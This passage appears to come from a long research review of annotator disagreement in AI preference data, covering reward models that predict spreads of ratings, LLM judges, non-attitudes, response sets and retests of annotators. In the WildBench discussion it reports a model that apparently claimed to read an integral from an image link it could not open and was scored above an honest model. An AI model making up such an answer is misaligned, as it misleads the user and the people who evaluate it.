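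The other two designs let the model represent disagreement among annotators. The first builds on earlier models that predict a mean and a variance, and it predicts an average score and a spread for each response. Zhang and colleagues treat a difference of less than 0.5 between two responses' scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything more as a significant one. Training adjusts the averages and spreads so that the predicted shares of these verdicts resemble the annotators' actual votes.

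In the second design, the model predicts what share of annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. To measure how divisive the response is, Zhang and colleagues multiply the predicted shares for 1 and 5. If the model predicts that 30 per cent of annotators will give a 1 and 30 per cent will give a 5, the result is 0.09. If it predicts that nearly everyone will give a 3, the result is close to zero.

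Predicting a spread is not enough by itself. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that the size of the spreads cannot be learned from votes for a winner alone, because doubling every average and every spread leaves each predicted probability unchanged. The boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 set the scale, but they require annotators to report ties and the strength of their preferences. When Zhang and colleagues trained an earlier version on wins alone, its AUROC was 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and its accuracy fell to 53 and 57 per cent. In the newer anchor-guidance paper's tests, a plain average-and-spread model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry.

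Later work suggests that disagreement can be predicted, but only weakly. The reward model in *Diffusion Reward Models* starts from random noise and refines it into a score, so repeating the process gives a distribution of scores for one response. For helpfulness, the scores formed separate clusters for 63.2 per cent of the responses that received both low and high ratings from annotators, and for 37.6 per cent of those on which annotators differed by at most one point. Clusters are therefore a weak guide to whether annotators disagreed about a particular response.

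Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked language models with 8 to 671 billion parameters to estimate what share of annotators would choose each label. The language models' best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23 on HelpSteer2 and 0.46 on a collection of posts that annotators had checked for hate speech. Much smaller models trained on the human labels reached 0.55 on the hate speech posts but only 0.02 on HelpSteer2. Much of the disagreement over AI responses may therefore depend on who the annotators were, or on chance, rather than on anything in the text.

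Ni and colleagues also found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse than ordinary chat models where annotators disagreed most. In the sample of hate-speech and emotion cases the researchers read, the reasoning models usually focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way.

Even successful prediction would not settle the dispute with the error view, because mistakes can be predictable too. The model that Peters and colleagues trained to find mistaken search ratings did so at least as well as any of these reward models found contested pairs. Annotators may make careless mistakes on long or technical responses, and their tastes in such responses may also differ. A reward model can learn either pattern.

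### Judges that always want a winner

Many developers now use a language model as a judge instead of a reward model. The judge receives a prompt and two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested a model as a judge using the instructions from Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.1 per cent of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8 per cent of the contested ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often for contested pairs (57.3 per cent) than for agreed ones (64.6 per cent), but it did so for 65.0 per cent of the most sharply contested pairs.

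A judge that must pick one response can favour one policy over another that is just as defensible. Zhang and colleagues looked at contested MultiPref pairs with prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness. When one response complied with the request and the other refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. When both refused, a refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help was chosen 77 per cent of the time, while one that plainly stated an inability to comply was chosen 22 per cent.

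The judge also gave lower scores to clarifying questions. On prompts too vague to have one obvious meaning, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while responses that asked what the user meant averaged 6.9. Either can be a sensible way to handle a vague request, but a company that trains its model to ask will get lower scores on a benchmark that uses this judge.

To see how much this affects a real benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used their rating-share model to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, which takes its questions from real conversations, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and it lost in five of those six.

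One of the top three cases fits the pluralist view poorly. A user posted a link to an image and asked for the integral in it. One model claimed to read the integral from the image and scored 8, while another said it could not view images and scored 3. If the first model could not open the link either, it made up its answer, and anyone who preferred that answer was fooled.

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks to avoid penalising legitimate choices. Like filtering out doubtful labels, this leaves a benchmark that no longer tests how a model handles questions that divide people.

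The judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones have related weaknesses. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against annotators who could call a tie. A rule that always gave the most common human verdict was right 66.0 per cent of the time, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it, with 68.8 per cent. Ten of the twelve chose the longer response more often than people did, so they systematically take one side on verbosity, the most common cause in the table of disagreements.

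Jha tested three open models from 2026 on MultiPref, and all of them agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha couldn't establish why. The models also reversed their verdict on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs when the responses were swapped, so many of their confident choices reflected the order of the responses. Neither study repeats the comparison between contested and agreed pairs, so it is unclear how often a current judge picks a winner when people are split. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that relying on one judge has the same problem as using the majority label, and recommends reporting the verdicts of several judges.

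### Which preferences a reward model should follow

A developer may need to exclude even a sincere preference from training. In a MultiPref pair that Zhang and colleagues classify under safety, a user asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response lists some, and the other explains that physical discipline is not acceptable. An annotator who prefers the list may have read both responses carefully and might choose it again a month later. The developer can still decide not to train on that preference, because the animal's interests also matter and the label records only what the annotator prefers.

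Saravanan and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own proofs, which concern disagreement that persists when the same people answer again. They don't claim that all such disagreement is "normatively meaningful pluralism". Somebody has to decide which differences deserve respect, and the votes alone can't determine that. Xu and colleagues define errors as labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or a misunderstood instruction. That definition excludes a careless vote for the list of punishments but not a considered one. If variation is valuable in itself, they need another reason to exclude the considered vote.

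The most common disagreements in the table may not reflect differences in values. Length and format are matters of taste, and it seems a stretch to call a preference for bullet points a human value. A user who wants a shorter answer can also ask for one, and disputes over vague prompts often disappear once the user explains what they meant. For these pairs, a developer may only need to build a model that follows instructions and asks questions when it should, rather than one that represents a divided population. The case for pluralism is stronger for refusals, sensitive subjects and creative work, where more information from the user would not always settle what a good response is.

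Small annotator panels make it difficult to preserve minority views, even where the case for doing so is strong. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators judged whether each social media post was hateful or merely offensive. It argues that averaging their votes presents a value-laden judgement as a fact and makes models overconfident about the posts that divide people. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that reward models may have the same flaw. It also concedes that when two annotators outvote a third, the third may have misread the post. A developer who keeps every lone dissenting vote will therefore keep some misreadings too.

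Xu and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases that require a single decision. When judges on a court disagree, the majority's ruling binds everyone, but the court also publishes the dissenting opinions, which later courts can consult. A dataset could likewise keep each annotator's vote and reasons alongside the majority label. Developers could then reconsider a decision, though the outvoted people would still get a model trained on the majority's choice.

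Like the error view, the pluralist view assumes that each annotator had a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that critics of majority labels have mostly challenged the idea that combining votes recovers one true signal, and have paid less attention to whether each annotator had a preference at all.

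## The view that many labels express no settled preference

Annotators who must choose between two responses will pick one even when the choice does not matter to them. On the unsettled-preference view, many annotators had no preference to report, or had an opinion they could not express on the form.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no stable preference when they answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) focus instead on annotators who clearly think more than one answer is acceptable but have to pick one.

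### What survey researchers found

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were so weakly correlated that many people seemed to be responding almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey offers "I don't know", the pattern of answers changes sharply. Well-informed people give non-attitudes too, if they have never considered the question.

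The psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995 how people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher score when rating each on a scale. They also respond differently to a 90 per cent survival rate and a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. John Zaller, who studied political opinion, argued in 1992 that people hold a mixture of considerations on most topics and answer from whichever is on their mind. Someone who gives a different answer a month later may be equally sincere both times.

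The reversals between choosing and rating are a problem for reward modelling because developers collect both kinds of data. Annotators rated single responses for HelpSteer2 and compared pairs for HelpSteer3-Preference. If an annotator's ranking depends on whether they are asked to rate or compare, they have no single true ranking for either dataset to record.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that comparing two actual responses can be easier than answering an abstract political question. They expect preferences to be least stable when annotators judge harm, political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice.

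### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four kinds and propose ways to detect each.

| Kind of label | What produces it | How to detect it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Very different answers when the same item comes back later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers to the same question in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
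| Measurement artifact | The annotator is confused or inattentive, or the layout affects the choice | A different choice when the responses swap places, or a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real taste or value, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Steady answers over time and across wordings, which also predict behaviour | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

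Repeating questions can't reveal every problem with the instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, although they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues would have the developer improve the instructions. A pluralist could reply that the second annotator wants emotional support from a helpful assistant, so their reading of the word is itself a preference. On that view, a stricter definition would make the two agree only by excluding one annotator's preference.

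An unstable preference can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who would pick response A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. But an annotator who always picks the response shown first would also choose A 75 per cent of the time if A came first in three out of four showings. Existing statistical models can estimate how noisy each annotator is, but Ghafouri and colleagues object that a single measure of noise would treat both annotators as unreliable in the same way, even though only the first annotator's choices give the developer information about the responses.

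### Repeated ratings in PRISM

PRISM is a 2024 dataset in which people talked to AI models and scored the responses on a scale up to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted two scores as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4 per cent of their similar pairs. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is normal rather than the fault of a few bad annotators.

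That figure is weak evidence of unstable preferences, because the researchers matched pairs by prompt, not by response. PRISM participants usually saw several models answer their opening message, and anyone who liked one answer and disliked another would give them very different scores. The overall conflict rate also barely changed with the matching threshold. It was 54.0 per cent when prompts only had to be loosely similar and 54.8 per cent when they had to be practically identical. If unstable reactions to similar prompts were the main cause, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike.

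The main results also give a much lower conflict rate for all annotators together, 19.9 per cent (136 of 683 pairs). Only 65 of those 136 conflicts involved the same response as well as the same prompt.

The better evidence comes from 44 cases in which an annotator gave conflicting scores to an identical prompt and response from the same model. The scores were 35 points apart on average. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57 per cent) as non-attitudes and 14 (32 per cent) as constructed preferences.

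| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective questions | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks such as creative writing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The constructed preferences are easier to understand than the greeting scores. When a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, the AI declined to take a side, and one annotator scored the response 87 one time and 54 another. The response could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. Another user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on writing a cookbook. One annotator scored that response 100 and later 50.

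Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases in which the scores disagreed, so the 57 per cent is a share of those conflicts and doesn't show how often people contradict themselves. The selection probably also over-represents greetings, since a model is much more likely to repeat itself word for word after "Hello" than after a request for a story.

The classification also depended heavily on the content of the exchange. The researchers generally called a conflict a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the exchange. The same jump in scores on a political question would count as a constructed preference. They acknowledge that the two categories can look identical in the data and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

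On the error view, the annotator who scored the greeting may have moved the slider without much thought. Ghafouri and colleagues blame confusion or inattention when an annotator gave 91 to a response that only repeated the user's words. There is no obvious reason to explain a score of 10 for a friendly greeting differently. They answer that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but such checks don't rule out a careless moment later. The annotator may even have had a reason, if the greeting looked good beside one set of replies and dull beside another.

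For training a reward model, it hardly matters whether people have stable preferences about greetings. The subjective, political and creative cases matter more, and none of those 18 cases was a non-attitude. This small sample suggests that people have reasons for their judgements on such material but weigh those reasons differently on different occasions.

### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

In PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and found seven pairs. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. For the other four, they decided in advance which prompt a sensible person should find more harmful.

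On the three pairs of equivalent prompts, annotators scored the two prompts within 15 points of each other 70.8 per cent of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. On the other four pairs, they scored the prompts in the wrong order, by more than 15 points, 7.9 per cent of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version that asked for injuries.

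Of all 673 comparisons, 11.6 per cent were strongly inconsistent. The paper also gives a rate of 35.7 per cent, but that figure includes every gap of 15 points or more, even between prompts that should get different scores.

The three equivalent pairs show that wording can have two quite different effects.

| Subject of the prompts | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Annotators more than 30 points apart |
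|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app prompts, more than a fifth of annotators changed their scores a lot, but in both directions, and the averages barely changed. A developer could deal with that by asking more people. For the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, and adding annotators would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

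However, the reactor prompts may not be equivalent. The first asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the second asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but an annotator could reasonably find the first more sinister. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that independent checks would strengthen the result.

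PRISM participants scored responses one at a time, and PluriHarms annotators scored prompts with no response at all, so neither dataset tests how people choose between two responses. Someone whose score for a response falls from 87 to 54 may still prefer it to a poor response both times. The results show that people use a 100-point scale inconsistently, but not how many preference pairs would get a different winner the second time.

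### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what would happen if a developer dropped inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept the theme labels all three agreed on. They then compared how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. If the ratio of the two is near 1, the annotator's scores for prompts on one theme are about as scattered as those for unrelated prompts.

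This ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. For example, five prompts about self-harm might range from a question about helplines to a request for methods. One annotator might score them 5, 10, 60, 90 and 100, while another scores all five between 85 and 95. If the two have similar spreads across the rest of the dataset, the first counts as far less consistent, although that annotator may only have paid more attention to how the prompts differ.

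The half of the annotators with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this difference in their abstract as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

To test the effect on majority labels, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled it harmful if most of the five scored it above the midpoint. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In their detailed results, the label changed for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11 per cent) when only the more consistent half of annotators could vote, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half could. The 18.6 per cent figure appears to add the two experiments together, since 28 prompts would be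 just under 19 per cent.

The ratio also correlated at −0.65 with harm scores, so annotators with more scattered scores tended to find the prompts less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency makes labels more permissive, rather than adding random noise that cancels out. But a filter based on this ratio may mainly remove permissive people who judge each prompt on its details. It would then penalise unusual but sincere annotators, as the reliability weights used by Huang and colleagues do.

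Another reason not to treat the ratio as a mark of bad annotators is that, in Ghafouri and colleagues' own statistical model, it varied much more between themes than between people, with variances of 0.036 and 0.008. Age, income, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency depends on how an annotator interacts with a subject and isn't a fixed trait. They also say that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting annotators this way produces a better reward model.

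### When more than one answer is acceptable

An annotator can also have a stable view that the form can't record. Guerdan and colleagues use the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a rater may consider several ratings correct. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a 2024 workshop paper, identifies two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what the speaker meant, and it is vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

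Most annotation tasks use forced choice, in which the rater has to pick one option. The alternative is to ask for every option the rater finds reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call these options a response set. When the options are yes and no, for example, the response set can be yes, no or both.

Suppose that 30 per cent of annotators accept only response A, 20 per cent accept only response B, and 50 per cent accept both. If the form lets them tick every acceptable response, 80 per cent will tick A and 70 per cent will tick B. If they have to choose one, the result depends on how the middle group decides:

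- If those who accept both pick A 80 per cent of the time, A gets 30 + 40 = 70 per cent of the votes.
- If they pick A only 20 per cent of the time, A gets 30 + 10 = 40 per cent.

The majority label changes from A to B, although nobody has changed their mind about whether either response is acceptable. Annotators who accept both might pick the longer response or the last one they read. Picking the last one read could explain the slight lean towards the second response in HelpSteer2-Preference, though other explanations are possible.

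An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out how the votes arise. It starts with the response sets that people would consistently give if they read carefully. Some people then make mistakes, for example by overlooking a good point in one response. Finally, those who still accept more than one option have to pick one. In matrix form,

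observed votes = F × E × θ

where θ contains the share of people with each response set, E gives the probability of each mistake, and F gives the probability that someone with a given response set picks each option.

In the example, θ is 30 per cent for A only, 20 per cent for B only and 50 per cent for both. If a tenth of those who would accept both overlook the merits of B, the shares become 35, 20 and 45 per cent. If the people who accept both pick A 80 per cent of the time, A gets 35 + 36 = 71 per cent of the labels. The mistakes moved A's share by one point, whereas changing how people choose between acceptable responses moved it by 30 points.

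A developer who sees only the 70 per cent can't infer the response sets from it. It could mean that 70 per cent of annotators accept only A and 30 per cent accept only B, or that everyone accepts both and picks A 70 per cent of the time. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many combinations fit the same votes unless the form has a separate option for each possible response set. Saravanan and colleagues raise much the same difficulty by proving that the cause of a split can't be determined from anonymous votes.

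Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a clearly defined tie option to pairwise tasks, or "maybe" to yes-or-no questions. HelpSteer3-Preference has no tie option, so annotators who think two valid responses are equally good have to record at least a slight preference.

However, people can accept two responses and still prefer one, as when a reader thinks two poems are both fine but likes one much more. A response set omits that preference. A forced choice records it, but not that the reader would have been happy with either poem. A developer who wants to know both has to ask annotators which responses they accept and which one they prefer.

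### How forced choice affects the selection of judges

Developers usually choose the language model judge that agrees most often with human forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tested this method on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen this way performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen with response sets.

The tasks in the earlier version included rating text for relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Guerdan and colleagues measured how well judges performed two later jobs, deciding what to filter out and estimating how common a property was. They found that models resolve doubtful cases differently. When a judge called a summary not fluent, for example, the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10 to 53 per cent, depending on the model. A judge can therefore accept the same answers as people but seem unreliable because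 it picks a different one when forced to choose, or it can agree with people's choices while disagreeing about which answers are acceptable.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the datasets contained no human response sets. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who chose a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one, and they tried a range of rates based on the models' behaviour. At assumed rates below about 20 to 30 per cent, the best method that uses the spread of forced-choice votes did almost as well as response sets. The difference grew at higher rates.

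The method also assumes that all raters with the same response set have the same chance of picking each option. This assumption would be wrong if, among people who accept both responses, some reliably pick the short one and others the long one. "Worse" here means worse at matching the response sets that the researchers inferred for people. A developer who cares which acceptable response people prefer would need a different test.

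Measuring real response sets may not be expensive. In the simulations, 100 items with both response-set and forced-choice ratings were enough to estimate how people turn response sets into choices, and judges selected with that estimate were nearly as good as those selected with complete information. However, Guerdan and colleagues warn that asking people to consider every option may take more effort and raise the cost of each rating.

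### Random choices and habits

Labels from people with no preference do limited harm if those people choose at random. In the earlier 60:40 example, only about 20 per cent of people leaned towards A, so the vote makes the preference for A look more widespread than it is. But the majority label is still correct, and more votes will make it more reliable.

The result can change if people with no preference choose by habit. Suppose B is longer, and the 80 per cent with no preference pick the longer response 70 per cent of the time. A then gets 24 per cent from them and 20 per cent from the people who prefer it, or 44 per cent in total, so B becomes the majority label although nobody preferred it. Developers can cancel out a habit of picking the first response by showing the pair in both orders, but this doesn't work for length, because B is longer in either position. A reward model trained on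 many such pairs may learn to give longer responses higher scores.

An annotator who consistently chooses longer responses has, on the pluralist view, a taste that a reward model should perhaps respect. On the unsettled-preference view, the annotator may be happy with either response and choose the longer one only to finish the task. Showing the same pair again would expose many annotators who choose at random, but not those who accept either response and always pick the longer one. Asking annotators whether they would mind getting the other response would be more informative.

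## Can labelling error and real difference be told apart?

Saravanan and colleagues proved that no one can tell from anonymous votes why annotators disagree. Developers can learn more by asking the same people again, asking them for reasons, or recording who cast each vote and looking for patterns.

### The arithmetic of asking twice

Suppose every annotator has a settled choice for each preference pair, but gives the other answer with probability e because of a slip. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define the settled choice as the answer a person would give most often if they judged the same item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. Someone who sees a pair twice gives the same answer if they slip neither time or both times:

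retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If people repeat their answer 68 per cent of the time, e is 0.2, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04.

Two different people who share a settled choice would also agree 68 per cent of the time, since the calculation is the same whether the two answers come from one person or two. Two people with opposite settled choices agree only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. If d is the chance that two annotators have opposite settled choices, then

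agreement between people = 0.68 × (1 − d) + 0.32 × d

If different people agree 60 per cent of the time, d is 0.08/0.36, or about 22 per cent. About 15 of every 40 disagreements are between people who really differ, and the other 25 are caused by slips.

The same reasoning can correct a vote share. For two options, Gordon and colleagues' formula is (p − e)/(1 − 2e), where p is the observed share and e is the rate of slips. If e is 0.2, a 60:40 vote becomes 67:33. Slips pull votes towards an even split, so correcting for them makes the majority larger, but in this example a third of annotators still prefer the other response.

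The three readings of a 60:40 vote predict different retest results. If all 40 votes for B are mistakes, e is 0.4, and people should repeat their answer only 52 per cent of the time. If 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, everyone should repeat their answer. If 80 people choose at random and the other 20 always choose A, answers should be repeated 60 per cent of the time. A retest can therefore easily detect firm differences between people, but it would take a few hundred repeated judgements to tell 52 per cent from 60.

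### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that e is the same for every person and every pair. Suppose instead that annotators make no errors on 36 per cent of pairs and choose at random on the other 64 per cent. Retest agreement is again 68 per cent (36 plus half of 64). But if different people agree 60 per cent of the time, they have opposite settled choices on 8 per cent of pairs instead of 22. The retest figure alone doesn't show which situation a developer is in.

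The calculation also assumes that people have forgotten their first answer. If a quarter of the second answers repeat a remembered choice, agreement among the rest is only 57 per cent, and the error rate e is about 0.31. People with identical settled choices would then agree 57 per cent of the time, so an observed 60 per cent would be no evidence of real differences. A longer gap between the two answers makes people less likely to remember the first, but it gives them more time to change their minds.

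Finally, having annotators label the same pairs twice measures labelling error only if their mistakes in the two rounds are independent. An annotator who always chooses the response on the left will be perfectly consistent unless the researchers swap the responses the second time, and one who habitually picks the longer response will be consistent even if they do.

### What retests have found

Gordon and colleagues used a collection of 1.8 million online comments that annotators had judged toxic or not toxic, with 100,696 repeated judgements. The error rate e averaged 0.122 but was higher for divisive comments. When 55 to 60 per cent of annotators had called a comment toxic, individual annotators contradicted themselves 29 per cent of the time, which implies that e is about 0.18. Correcting for this error rate changes a 60:40 vote to about 65:35, so most of the minority vote remains.

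In a second collection, annotators rated web pages for adult content, and e was only 0.054. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer would have matched 79.1 per cent of individual labels before any correction, and 79.5 per cent after Gordon and colleagues corrected for slips. So almost all the disagreement was between people who would have repeated their own answers if asked again.

They also checked the correction on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times. They took that person's most common answer as the settled one. The correction moved the estimated accuracy of the imaginary classifier 27 per cent of the way towards the right figure.

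In both collections, people judged one text at a time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest on preference pairs, which was planned, unlike the repeated ratings in PRISM. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote both answers, one with access to personal facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten people judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

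| First answer | Same response preferred again | Retest agreement | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.15 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.20 |

Slight preferences were not much more stable than coin tosses, and the researchers used only strong preferences to test their reward model. But there were so few comparisons that the difference in stability between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The overall rate could plausibly be from 57 to 79 per cent, which puts e between about 0.12 and 0.31.

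The implied values of e may also be too high, because participants could answer "about the same". Someone who moved from "A slightly better" to a tie counts as inconsistent but has not reversed their preference. In the whole study, 18 per cent of answers were ties. At that rate, 13 or 14 of the 24 changed answers would be moves to a tie. Ties can also make a large difference to agreement between people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44 per cent of the time but chose opposite winners in only 10 per cent of cases.

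The three-day retest can't show how much people really differ, because each participant judged answers to their own questions, and nobody else judged the same pairs. Self-agreement and agreement between people need to be measured with the same annotators and the same pairs, so another study can't supply the missing figure. For example, *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports about 70 per cent agreement between different people on preference pairs, although it calls this "intra-annotator", which normally means a person's agreement with themselves. Comparing that figure with the retest's 68 per cent self-agreement would suggest that people agree with strangers slightly more than with themselves. The comparison is meaningless because the two studies had different people, responses and rules for ties.

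Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, did collect both, but for ratings of similarity rather than preference. Eight annotators rated how alike two responses were on a five-point scale, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Each annotator rated three pairs again, at least 12 items later and with the two responses in swapped order, giving 24 repeats for each kind of rating.

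| Rating | Same person gave the identical rating | Same person within one point | Different people within one point | Krippendorff's alpha between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.373 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.329 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.606 |

When annotators repeated a rating, none changed it by more than one point, yet different annotators' ratings were further apart than that in about a fifth of comparisons. This suggests that individuals had stable views and that those views differed. However, the repeats came in the same round, so people may have remembered their ratings. With only 24 repeats, the true rate of larger changes could also be as high as about 12 per cent. Some of the differences between annotators may come from how they use the scale, for example if one rarely gives a 5. Differences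 of that kind would not matter in a direct choice between two responses.

### Asking for reasons and checking them

A retest shows that someone changed their answer, but not why. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, asked four annotators to label 500 items, explain each label in one sentence, and later judge the explanations. The task was natural language inference, in which an annotator reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence is true, false or undetermined. Annotators could choose more than one label per item.

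At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who wrote them, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

In one item, the premise gives a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second sentence puts the cost at up to $5. Two annotators called the second sentence undetermined because the premise gives no maximum, and all four annotators later accepted their explanations. A third called it true, but later rejected their own explanation, as did the other three. The fourth called it false because the premise mentions cents, not $5, and later rejected that explanation too, although two of the others accepted it. By the study's definition, both "true" and "false"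 are errors.

Annotators stood by 89 per cent of their explanations. They had chosen 878 distinct labels across the 500 items, and 129 of these, or 15 per cent, were errors. Removing the errors raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and left an average of 1.5 labels per item. The dataset therefore contained both mistakes and differences that people still defended after reading the opposing explanations. The items were drawn from cases that had already divided annotators, so the 15 per cent isn't a general error rate.

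The number of errors found depends on whose judgment counts. For 92 of the 153 "undetermined" explanations that failed one of the two checks, the annotator who wrote the explanation stood by it but the other annotators did not support it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues don't count these as errors. If a label instead needed an explanation that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, 236 labels would fail, not 129. Someone who takes the error view could argue that three trained annotators had spotted a mistake the writer couldn't see. A pluralist could reply that this is still majority voting, but on explanations instead of labels.

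People's judgements of their own explanations can mislead as well. An annotator may reject an explanation because it was badly worded, or because a colleague's was persuasive, even though the original label was sincere. Another may defend a careless answer. The procedure is also slow. Each person spent about 26 hours labelling and 15 hours judging, which adds up to roughly 20 minutes of work per item.

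### Finding the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether methods that take less work could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of the top 100 were errors, along with average precision, which is 100 if all the errors are ranked first and about 15 for a random order.

| How labels were ranked | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
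|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 14.7 |
| How readily a small model learned the label in training | 24 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 46 | 31.3 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 35 | 32.5 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 42 | 40.8 |
| The other annotators' judgements of the explanations | 47 | 46.5 |

Labels with few votes were more likely to be errors, which partly supports the error view. But a developer who discarded the 100 most suspicious labels, judged by the four annotators' votes, would remove 42 errors and 58 labels that at least one author still defended. Using the small model's training record to rank labels with equal votes raised average precision to 50.4, the best result.

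Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had language models both write and check the explanations. The best result, from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, was an average precision of 26.8. The language models wrote explanations for nearly all three possible labels on every item, whereas the human annotators had explained 1.76 labels per item on average. If a model can justify almost any answer, a plausible justification is weak evidence that a person would give that answer. Newer, more capable models might do better, but they may share this problem.

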